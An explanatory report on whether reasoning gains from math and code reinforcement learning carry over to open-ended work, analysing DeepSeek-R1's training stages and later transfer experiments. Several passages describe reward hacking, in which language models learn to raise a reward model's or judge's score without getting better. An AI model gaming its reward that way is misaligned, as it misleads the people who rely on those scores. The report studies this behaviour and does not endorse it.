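# Whether reasoning gains from math and code reinforcement learning transfer to open-ended judgment

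## What the question is and the training methods behind it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method of training language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers have used this kind of training on a large scale since OpenAI introduced its o1 models in September 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. They apply it mostly to mathematics and computer code, where programs can check the answers. The resulting models are called reasoning models, and they write out a long chain of thought, or working, before answering.

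Much of what people want from a language model lies outside mathematics and code. No program can confirm that an essay is good or that a company should enter a new market. If training on mathematics and code also improves this kind of work, developers can keep training on problems whose answers are easy to check. Otherwise, they need another source of feedback for each kind of work, and models may become extraordinary at proofs while their advice improves slowly. Transfer is improvement on kinds of tasks that the training did not include, and researchers disagree about how much transfer there is from mathematics and code to other work.

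### From human text to a reward signal

A language model first learns to imitate text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers gather vast amounts of text, most of it written by people, and adjust the model to give a higher probability to each token (a word or a fragment of one) that actually comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). DeepSeek's V3, the model from which R1 was developed, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives from the training formula that every token counts equally at this stage, whether it comes from a textbook or a careless forum post. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to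 answer questions.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers write or collect pairs of requests and good answers, then train the model on the answers using the same next-word prediction as in pretraining. Everything the model learns about good answers at this stage comes from examples that someone chose.

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually comes next. In the scheme that OpenAI made standard, human raters rank between four and nine answers to the same request, and developers break each ranking into pairs. They then fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single score. If *d* is the score of answer *a* minus the score of answer *b*, the probability that a rater prefers *a* should equal 1 / (1 + e^−d). Equal scores therefore mean a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Finally, the language model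 writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update to the language model favours high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting far from the fine-tuned model it started as.

RLVR keeps the loop of attempt, score and update but replaces the reward model with a program. For mathematics, the program compares the final result with a known solution, and for code it runs tests. Here, "base model" means whatever model the training under study starts from, though pretraining researchers use the term for the model that pretraining produces.

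### One training step in DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1 and R1-Zero. R1 went through several stages of mixed training. R1-Zero was a simpler experiment that applied RLVR directly to the pretrained V3 model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. DeepSeek trained both with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

A step begins with a question from the training set. The model writes a group of answers to it, 16 in DeepSeek's runs, with enough randomness that they differ. The program scores each answer. For math, it looks for the result in a specified place, such as a box. For code, it compiles the answer and runs it against test cases. R1-Zero could also earn a format reward for putting its reasoning between designated markers, but the content of the reasoning was not scored.

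GRPO then turns rewards into advantages. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the model writes eight answers, two of them right, and each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25. Two answers lie 0.75 above it and six lie 0.25 below, so the average squared deviation is 0.1875 and the standard deviation, its square root, is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers the probability of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Because the whole answer shares one advantage, a muddled step inside a right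 answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem, and the useful steps stand out only over many attempts.

GRPO limits the size of each update in two ways. It clips the change, so that one round can alter the probability of what the model wrote by only a limited amount, and it subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced this copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The group mean replaces the "critic", a separate network that older algorithms use to estimate how well the model should do on each question.

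The same arithmetic gives quite different lessons as the number of right answers changes:

| Right answers out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
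| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. In the top and bottom rows, every answer has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. (In practice the formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) This happens even though the program graded all eight answers accurately, because GRPO learns from differences in reward. If *p* is the model's chance of solving a problem, the average size of the advantage in a large group is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is largest when *p* is one half. *Learning on the Job* (2025) concludes from this that the most informative training questions are those the model gets right half the time.

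Groups in which all answers score alike are common even in mathematics. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematical problems and found that this affected 28–45% of training batches. Across 245 training configurations, its frequency early in a run accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Some developers now discard questions that produce such groups.

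DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Each step used 512 answers, 16 for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. At five minutes an answer, human graders would have needed more than 440,000 hours. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

When the same step is applied to an essay prompt, the model writes eight essays of varying quality, but no program can tell which are better. A program with no test for quality has to give all eight the same score, which puts the group in the top or bottom row of the table. A program that counts words or looks for headings will give different scores, but the model will learn to write essays of the right length with headings. GRPO can use scores from any source, but essays lack a score that tracks their quality and continues to track it after millions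 of attempts to raise it.

A reward model can supply scores, but a language model trained against it tends to find answers that score well without being better, a failure called reward hacking. Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Anthropic split its preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, then trained language models against one reward model and graded them with the other. The two scores agreed at first, but as training pushed the reward higher, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other did. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, and Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. Other developers have since tried having a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

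### Definite answers, easy checks and open-ended judgment

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a task's suitability for RLVR depends on how easily its answers can be checked. Early commentary often described reasoning models as suited to questions with a definite right answer, but some of those answers are hard to check. Whether a certain chain of reactions will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it out takes a laboratory. A poem that has to satisfy a list of constraints has countless acceptable versions, but it is better suited to RLVR because checking the constraints is easy. The Allen Institute for AI had already trained its Tülu 3 models on tasks of this type in November 2024, rewarding them for keeping to a given length or for using or avoiding certain keywords.

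For training purposes, a task is therefore verifiable if a program can separate good attempts from bad ones efficiently and reliably enough to do so on a very large scale. Such a check may cover only a small part of the task. In the constrained poem, a program can confirm that every word begins with the letter *s*, but not that anyone would want to read the result. The rest falls under open-ended judgment, which covers work such as writing, strategy, planning and advice that has no single right answer and no automatic checker. Many professional tasks contain both parts. A program can look up the cases cited in a legal memo, for example, but the memo's author also had to decide which argument should come first.

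People can sometimes judge work that no program can check. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists tasks that are far easier to check than to solve, such as sudoku. Toner makes a similar point about softer work, saying that she is a terrible designer but can tell a professional logo from an amateur one. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between producing good work and recognising it the generation-verification gap. The gap gives developers some reason to hope that a language model could grade essays better than it writes them. Toner thinks this has to be tested in each field, because a model judge (a language model set to grade answers) may not reward what an expert would.

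She then asked where else, beyond mathematics and code, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, since they could train models directly on those subjects. She also asked how far gains in the graded subjects will spill over into other tasks, which would reduce the need for direct training. She saw reason to expect some spillover, because reasoning models had learned to notice a mistake, go back and try again, and to break a problem into parts, and both habits are useful outside mathematics. She guessed that automatic grading would reach a few more fields, covering a small share of what people want from AI, and that the resulting models would then need only modest sets of hand-made examples to do well in many others. She left open whether "modest" meant one set for a whole job, such as personal assistant, or a separate set for each task within it.

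### What researchers expected in January 2025

In the month of R1's release, Chris Barber (2025), in *Will Scaling Reasoning Models Like o3 and R1 Unlock Superhuman Reasoning?*, asked researchers a version of the second question. He offered three outcomes for further scaling: strong reasoning across most logic-bound tasks, some generalisation that might need retraining in each field, or very little generalisation. Because he asked about logic-bound tasks, which are an easier case than prose or strategy, the replies apply to open-ended work only by extension.

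The sharpest disagreement was over whether reasoning is one skill. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, thought it was wrong to predict minimal transfer because reasoning is general and serves many kinds of action, including planning. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen replied that transfer depends entirely on what developers scale up. The more they concentrate on a few domains such as coding, the less transfer he expected, since the models become ultra-specialised. If Besiroglu is right, more training on mathematics should keep improving a model's planning, whereas if Branwen is right, the benefit should level off or shrink as the model specialises.

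Ross Taylor, who had led reasoning work at Meta AI, expected general reasoning fairly soon if models themselves became good verifiers across domains. His forecast partly answers Toner's first question, since a model that can verify anything would make spillover unnecessary. Nathan Lambert, who led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, predicted superhuman performance where explicit verifiers exist. He expected reasoning to help elsewhere too, though perhaps not enough to justify its cost. Finbarr Timbers, formerly of DeepMind, also foresaw superhuman results on verifiable tasks. He said he found general transfer extremely plausible even though he saw no evidence of it, and others had little evidence to go on either.

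The human-data ceiling is the supposed limit on how good a model can become when its training signal comes only from human work or human ratings. Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what people write, and Toner observes that it naturally converges on human-level performance. Guo and colleagues likewise hold that training on human demonstrations caps a model at the level of its examples. RLVR has no such built-in limit, because a checker accepts a correct proof whether or not any person could have written it. If the ceiling exists, it would most affect open-ended judgment, because no program checks that work.

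### Three difficulties with the evidence

Open-ended work is hard to grade in tests for the same reason that it is hard to reward in training. In Anthropic's 2022 preference study, the company's researchers and its hired raters agreed on about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic had chosen the raters for their writing rather than for agreement, so the figure may not hold for other raters, but it indicates how often careful readers can disagree about which answer is better. Model judges are cheaper but have their own biases. When DeepSeek used its V3 model to compare pairs of answers for R1's reward model, it ran every comparison four times with the order of the answers shuffled, because position can affect the judgment. It kept only pairs with a clear margin, and it balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset, because length can also affect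 the judgment. A model that gains ten points with such a judge may be giving better advice or may have learned to match the judge's biases.

Reasoning models have also had more training than their predecessors, and they think for longer before answering. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the effects of these two changes. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed to be its base model. The reasoning model's scores rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. The older model scored a little below that line, and the gap is how much the newer model gained at equal length. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, the gap was 6 percentage points. Writing up to 30 times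 as much added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Longer thinking accounted for 63% of the gain on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of the AIME competition.

Ord based his split on a single pair of models, and the two parts are not independent, because the training taught the model to make use of such long chains. Two analysts at Epoch AI had earlier credited the training with about half the gain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's wider case about running costs, agrees with much of it but calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. Ord's three tests also all have checkable answers, so the proportions may be different for an essay. Whatever the proportions, the two effects are also hard to tell apart in open-ended work. When a reasoning model writes a better business plan than an ordinary model, the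 cause may be transfer from mathematics or the several thousand more words it spent on the problem.

AI companies also keep much of their training secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose and found that the average had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Laws in California and the European Union now require summaries of training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, judges the early summaries broad and vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, contributions from users and human trainers, and synthetic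 data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the European rules, applies one description of data types and quantities to that model and all its subsequent releases. Downloadable models are often little better documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. Some models are better documented, such as the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, whose makers published every training stage and data point.

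Transfer means improvement on tasks that were absent from the training, and it is very hard to study because outsiders seldom know what was absent. Toner had this problem with OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. Reasoning ability seemed to have spread beyond mathematics and code, but OpenAI had also trained the tool by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks made for the purpose. She could not tell whether those tasks produced most of its skill or only improved a skill that already existed. R1 raises the same doubt. One of Barber's respondents, who goes by Xeophon, said that R1 writes better and more creative stories than V3, and took this as a sign of generalisation. But R1's training included examples of non-reasoning work and rewards from a preference model as well as mathematics and code. DeepSeek published benchmark scores for the model at each stage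 of that training, so outsiders can examine its effects more closely than they can at most laboratories.

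## DeepSeek-R1: which training stage improved open-ended answers

*DeepSeek-R1* reports test scores for R1-Zero and for R1 at four points in its training. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other checkable problems raised R1's score on a mathematics competition by 15 points but had little effect on two tests of open-ended answers. The large gains on those two tests came in the last stage, when DeepSeek also began rewarding answers that a reward model preferred. DeepSeek concluded that reasoning training had "limited influence" on tests of user preference. The scores support that conclusion for the reasoning stage alone, but they don't show whether the last stage would have worked as well on a model that had not been trained to reason.

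### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero and R1 started from V3-Base, DeepSeek's pretrained model. DeepSeek had also turned V3-Base into an ordinary chatbot, V3, through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. V3 helped produce and grade R1's training data, and it is the natural baseline for R1.

R1-Zero became good at mathematics, but its output was hard to read, it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and general questions. DeepSeek then built R1 in four stages and named the intermediate versions Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

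The first stage taught the model to write in a readable style. DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning problems, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning to sound like a person thinking aloud, and a language model rewrote more of it in the same style. R1-Zero gave only a final answer after its reasoning, so DeepSeek used V3 to write a short worked solution for each problem. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this "cold-start" data to produce Dev1.

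In the second stage, DeepSeek trained Dev1 with GRPO on problems that a program could check, which produced Dev2. The collection contained 26,000 math questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. It rewarded the model for right answers and for keeping its chain of thought in one language. This stage comes closest to a test of transfer because the problems included no essays or requests for advice.

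In the third stage, DeepSeek sampled reasoning solutions from Dev2 and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 general examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, reusing part of V3's training data. For some of these, V3 also generated a chain of thought. In one published example, a request for a short poem with a set ending, the chain of thought lays out an underwater theme, a rhyme scheme and the content of each stanza before the poem begins. The general examples made up 22% of the collection but only about 6% of its tokens because they were shorter. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base, rather than Dev2, on the whole collection to make Dev3, so Dev3 learned to reason by imitating Dev2's solutions.

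The fourth stage, which produced the finished model, R1, was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For the last 400 steps, DeepSeek added general requests, including creative writing, editing and role-play, and scored the answers with reward models.

### How the scores changed

AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard both consist of open-ended requests. A language model (a version of GPT-4 Turbo in DeepSeek's tests) compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons won. AlpacaEval adjusts this percentage for answer length. Most of its requests are fairly easy and need little reasoning, such as naming famous actors who began their careers on Broadway.

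ArenaHard uses more difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, and it leans towards coding and mathematics. The judge must write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the two it is comparing. For both benchmarks, DeepSeek showed the judge only the text after the chain of thought, so that a long chain would not sway the verdict. Neither benchmark measures whether a business plan would succeed or whether advice would turn out well.

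For AIME 2024, the mathematics competition on which R1-Zero improved so much, DeepSeek averaged 64 attempts at each problem.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus RLVR | 24.7 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| Dev1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on cold-start data | 50.1 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus RLVR | 55.8 (+5.7) | 73.2 (−3.8) | 74.0 (+15.0) |
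| Dev3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on reasoning and general examples | 62.1 (+6.3) | 75.6 (+2.4) | 78.1 (+4.1) |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning, with preference rewards at the end | 87.6 (+25.5) | 92.3 (+16.7) | 79.8 (+1.7) |

The numbers in brackets give the change from the row above. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports the same scores.

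Between Dev1 and R1, the AlpacaEval score rose by 37.5 points. The reasoning stage accounts for 5.7 of them, or 15%, and the last stage for 25.5, or 68%. On AIME, by contrast, the reasoning stage accounts for 15 of the 20.8 points gained and the last stage for only 1.7. The ArenaHard score fell by 3.8 points during the reasoning stage. This is surprising because the benchmark leans towards coding and mathematics, so a model that has just improved at both ought to do better on it. DeepSeek gives no margin of error for the change, so the fall may be partly noise, but there is no sign of a gain like the one on AIME.

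The reasoning stage improved some work outside mathematics and code. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects, the score rose from 74.1 to 83.8. DeepSeek was also surprised to find that R1 beat V3 on questions in the humanities and social sciences, and suggested that a long chain of thought helps the model understand the question. But these questions have definite answers, and the training had included thousands of multiple-choice science questions. On IF-Eval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions such as a sentence limit, the reasoning stage added only 0.3 points.

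R1-Zero is a cleaner example of the same split because it was trained only with RLVR, starting from V3-Base. MMLU-Pro rose from 64.4 for V3-Base to 68.9 for R1-Zero, while IF-Eval fell from 58.6 to 46.6. DeepSeek published no AlpacaEval or ArenaHard scores for V3-Base, so it is unclear whether this training improved or worsened R1-Zero's open-ended answers.

### Why preference rewards came only at the end

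DeepSeek trained two reward models to score R1's responses to general requests. The safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 requests, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe, and it scored the whole response, including the chain of thought. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had compared, and it scored only the final answer to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The helpfulness scores therefore reflected human preferences only to the extent that V3's judgments did.

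DeepSeek found that training for longer on preference rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run described in the supplement, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, declined. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model.

The evidence for that explanation is indirect. A falling Codeforces score shows that the run was damaging the model's programming, but not that its essays or advice were getting worse. The same curves could appear if the reward model scored helpfulness accurately and the language model were only losing programming skill. Human ratings of the answers at several points in the run would distinguish the two explanations, but the supplement's account includes none.

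The 400 steps that DeepSeek settled on caused no such damage overall. R1 finished with a Codeforces rating of 2,029, up from 1,746 for Dev3. But the limit kept the only reinforcement learning aimed at open-ended answers very short compared with R1-Zero's 10,400 steps on checkable problems.

For tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. It reports some success with model judges that compare a short answer with a known solution, but says the method carried over poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. An outside researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* also said reward-based training is an imperfect fit for human reading preferences, because they are subjective.

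### Other explanations for the pattern

R1-Zero scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval, probably in large part because it presented its answers poorly. The score is therefore not good evidence that RLVR ruins a model's open-ended answers. The judge saw only the text after the reasoning, and in R1-Zero's solutions to reasoning problems that text was just the result. Dev1 scored twice as high after fine-tuning on a few thousand rewritten solutions to reasoning problems. Such examples can teach a model to explain itself clearly, but they contain little that would improve its judgment about an essay or a plan. Comparing Dev1 with Dev2 is thus a better way to measure the effect of reasoning training than any comparison with R1-Zero.

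An outside test also suggests that R1-Zero's weakness was specific to certain kinds of tasks. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports results for both models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles with checkable answers. R1-Zero solved 14% and R1 15.8%, and R1-Zero's reasoning showed little or no incoherence. On AlpacaEval, by contrast, they are 63 points apart. ARC Prize concluded that supervised fine-tuning is unnecessary for accurate, legible reasoning where answers are easy to verify, but necessary to make that reasoning more general.

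The last stage's gains may not all come from preference rewards. The first 1,300 steps were reasoning training, and DeepSeek published no scores from the point when preference rewards began. The rise in the Codeforces rating shows that R1's reasoning was still improving. But reasoning training alone is unlikely to explain most of the AlpacaEval gain, because the earlier reasoning stage added only 5.7 points to AlpacaEval while raising AIME by 15.

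DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons that V3 made using ArenaHard's own instructions to judges, which could also have inflated R1's ArenaHard score. R1 was in effect trained to meet the benchmark's judging criteria, although the benchmark uses a different judge. But the last stage closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap to 100 on both ArenaHard (16.7 of 24.4 points) and AlpacaEval (25.5 of 37.9). If the shared instructions were the main cause of the gain, R1 should have closed more of the gap on ArenaHard than on AlpacaEval, whose judge follows different and much shorter instructions.

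R1 may still have learned to write answers that language models generally rate highly, which would raise both scores. Votes from people are some evidence against this. A week after its release, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental Gemini model from Google, in a ranking that adjusts for style, including length and formatting. The votes show that people liked the finished model, but not which stage was responsible, because DeepSeek reports none for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3.

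### Whether reasoning made the last stage more effective

DeepSeek never applied the last training stage to a model without reasoning training. Reasoning might do little for open-ended answers by itself but still help a model benefit from preference rewards. A model that can draft an answer, find its weaknesses and revise it has more ways to reach answers that the reward model scores highly.

The nearest thing to the missing experiment is V3, which shares R1's base and had conventional training:

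| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | IF-Eval | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 70.0 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 39.2 |
| Dev3 | 62.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 79.8 |

Dev3 solved twice as many AIME problems as V3 but scored lower on the two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, even though its training included some of the general-task examples used to train V3. Strong reasoning and imitation of good answers were therefore not enough to match V3 on these tests. After the last training stage, R1 scored higher than V3 by 17.6 points on AlpacaEval and 6.8 on ArenaHard, though it was still slightly worse at following instructions.

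R1's lead over V3 is some evidence that reasoning and preference training work well together. DeepSeek based R1's preference training on the V3 pipeline, with a similar mix of answer pairs and requests, so V3 had comparable preference training without the long reasoning stages. But R1 also wrote a chain of thought before each answer, and the stages before its preference training all differed from V3's. Its lead could therefore come from thinking for longer rather than from responding better to preference rewards.

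*DeepSeek-R1* is not entirely consistent on this point. The main text says reasoning training had limited influence, while the supplement, comparing R1 with V3, says R1's better reasoning "translate[s]" into higher ArenaHard scores. If this means that reasoning alone raised the scores, the stage table contradicts it, because ArenaHard fell between Dev1 and Dev2. The two statements are compatible if reasoning helps mainly once a model has also learned what readers want.

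Which training stage helps may also depend on the kind of request, as results for OpenAI's o1-mini suggest. This small reasoning model, which DeepSeek tested for comparison, scored 92.0 on ArenaHard, almost level with R1, but only 57.8 on AlpacaEval, well below V3. Good reasoning may count for more on ArenaHard's technical requests than on AlpacaEval's easier ones. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published o1-mini's scores at each stage of its training.

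A direct test would be to fine-tune V3-Base on general examples alone, then give it the same 400 steps of preference training. If the resulting model gained as much as R1 did, reasoning training would have contributed little to the gains in the last stage. The test would have been fairly cheap, since DeepSeek estimates that the computing for R1's training cost $82,000, excluding R1-Zero and the preparation of fine-tuning data.

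### What DeepSeek changed in V4

DeepSeek has since abandoned the combined final stage. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it now trains more than ten specialist models, each with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its own field, then trains a single model to match their predictions on text that the single model generates. The company says this avoids the performance loss that often occurs when one reinforcement learning run mixes several kinds of reward. It has also replaced the type of reward model it used for R1 with a model that grades answers against rubrics.

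The new method could give cleaner evidence about transfer, because DeepSeek trains the mathematics specialist separately from the others. DeepSeek would only need to test that specialist on essays and advice before merging it with the rest. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't report those scores in its account of the training, or any open-ended scores from before and after the merger, so it adds no stage-by-stage evidence to the evidence from R1.

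## Experiments that train on math or code alone

DeepSeek trained R1 on a mix of many kinds of data, so R1's scores cannot fully isolate the effect of math. Other researchers have run smaller experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others. The most consistent result is that reinforcement learning on math problems brings modest gains on code and science questions, and usually does less harm elsewhere than SFT on written solutions to the same problems. The studies disagree on most other points. Some of the largest reported gains probably came from the model learning to put its answers in a form that the grading program could read.

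### The same problems taught in two ways

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a measure of transfer called the Transferability Index. For each test, they take the relative gain, which is the new score minus the old score, divided by the old score. They average these gains over a group of tests and compare the result with the same average for mathematics:

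Index = (average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain on math tests) × 100%

An index of 50% means the percentage gain in scores outside mathematics was half the percentage gain in math scores. A negative index means scores outside mathematics fell while math scores rose. Huan and colleagues calculate one index for "other reasoning" (code, science, planning and healthcare exams) and another for "non-reasoning" tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions.

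They first audited more than 20 downloadable reasoning models. In their published comparison, all nine models trained by SFT have a negative non-reasoning index, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning have a positive one. But seven of the nine SFT models started as finished chat models, which already followed instructions well, so further training could weaken that ability. All six reinforcement learning models started as pretrained models, which had more room to improve. The contrast also disappears between two models of similar size, LIMO-32B, trained by SFT, with an index of −6.7%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, with −6.8%.

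To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues trained the same pretrained model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same 47,000 math problems, once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning (RL). For SFT, a larger Qwen model wrote solutions, and the smaller model learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO for 140 steps and rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives the scores of the starting model, the SFT model that imitated long reasoning, and the RL model.

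| Test | Subject | Base | SFT | RL | Relative gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Math | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 | +328% |
| AIME 2025 | Math | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 | +309% |
| MATH-500 | Math | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 | +45% |
| OlympiadBench | Math | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 | +21% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | +35% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | +37% |
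| ACPBench | Planning puzzles | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | +511% |
| HeadQA | Healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | +7% |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval | Spotting false statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | +14% |

The RL model improved on all twelve tests. The SFT model did almost as well on most of the math tests, but its scores fell on all four non-reasoning tests (the last four rows). Huan and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well and that SFT often makes a model forget general abilities.

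### Two tests supply most of the measured transfer

The RL model's average relative gain was 1.76 on the math tests and 0.52 on the non-reasoning tests, which gives an index of 29%. CoQA accounts for 88% of the non-reasoning gain. Without it, the average falls to 0.08 and the index to about 5%.

ACPBench dominates the other-reasoning index in the same way. The four scores give an index of 84%, or 15% without ACPBench. (Huan and colleagues print 79.6%, which is what the same scores give if gains are counted in percentage points. They also print an average of 60.0 for the RL model's four other-reasoning scores, which actually average 51.0.)

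Both tests have suspiciously low starting scores. The ACPBench questions used here are multiple-choice, and 10.7% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. CoQA consists of short questions about a passage, and a model that can solve 60% of MATH-500 should often answer them correctly. The starting model probably knew more than its scores suggest but answered in the wrong format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a clear case of this problem, in which a base model scored only 13% on MATH-500, largely because it didn't follow the template that the grading program used to find its answer.

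Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and their results strengthen the suspicion. They trained the same Qwen model for 200 steps on 48,000 problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. Before training, the model scored 54.3 on ACPBench, not 10.7 as in the original experiment, and training raised its score to 66.1. On CoQA, its score rose from 11.8 to 53.6. They graded CoQA by how closely the words of the model's answer matched those of the reference answer, so a long reply scores badly even if it contains the correct answer.

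Applying the index to both sets of scores gives these results:

| Tests included | Huan and colleagues | Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All four other-reasoning tests | 84% | 20% |
| The same without ACPBench | 15% | 16% |
| All four non-reasoning tests | 29% | 125% |
| The same without CoQA | 5% | −1% |

The two groups' results seem quite different with every test included but nearly agree without ACPBench and CoQA, even though the second group used a different fourth math test. Training on mathematics produced a small proportional gain on science, code and healthcare exams, and almost no average gain on the remaining tests.

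Relative gains make transfer look small here because the model's AIME scores started low and then quadrupled. When gains are measured in percentage points, the other-reasoning ratio without ACPBench is 36% in the first experiment and 32% in the second. The non-reasoning ratio without CoQA is 15% in the first and 1% in the second. The near-zero averages in the second experiment mask changes in individual scores. The score for common sense about time rose by 13.5 points, while the scores for following instructions and spotting false statements each fell by almost 7.

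Some of the evidence that SFT destroys general abilities has the same weakness. In the repeated experiment, the SFT version of Qwen scored 56.1 on GPQA's graduate-level science questions but 0.0 on another science test, a gap that forgotten science cannot explain. Cheng, Huang and colleagues allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens on GPQA but only 4,096 on the other test, so the model may have run out of tokens before it finished reasoning. The SFT models also scored 2.3 and 0.0 on HaluEval, where random guessing would get about half the questions right, which suggests unreadable answers rather than poor judgment.

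### Which subjects help one another

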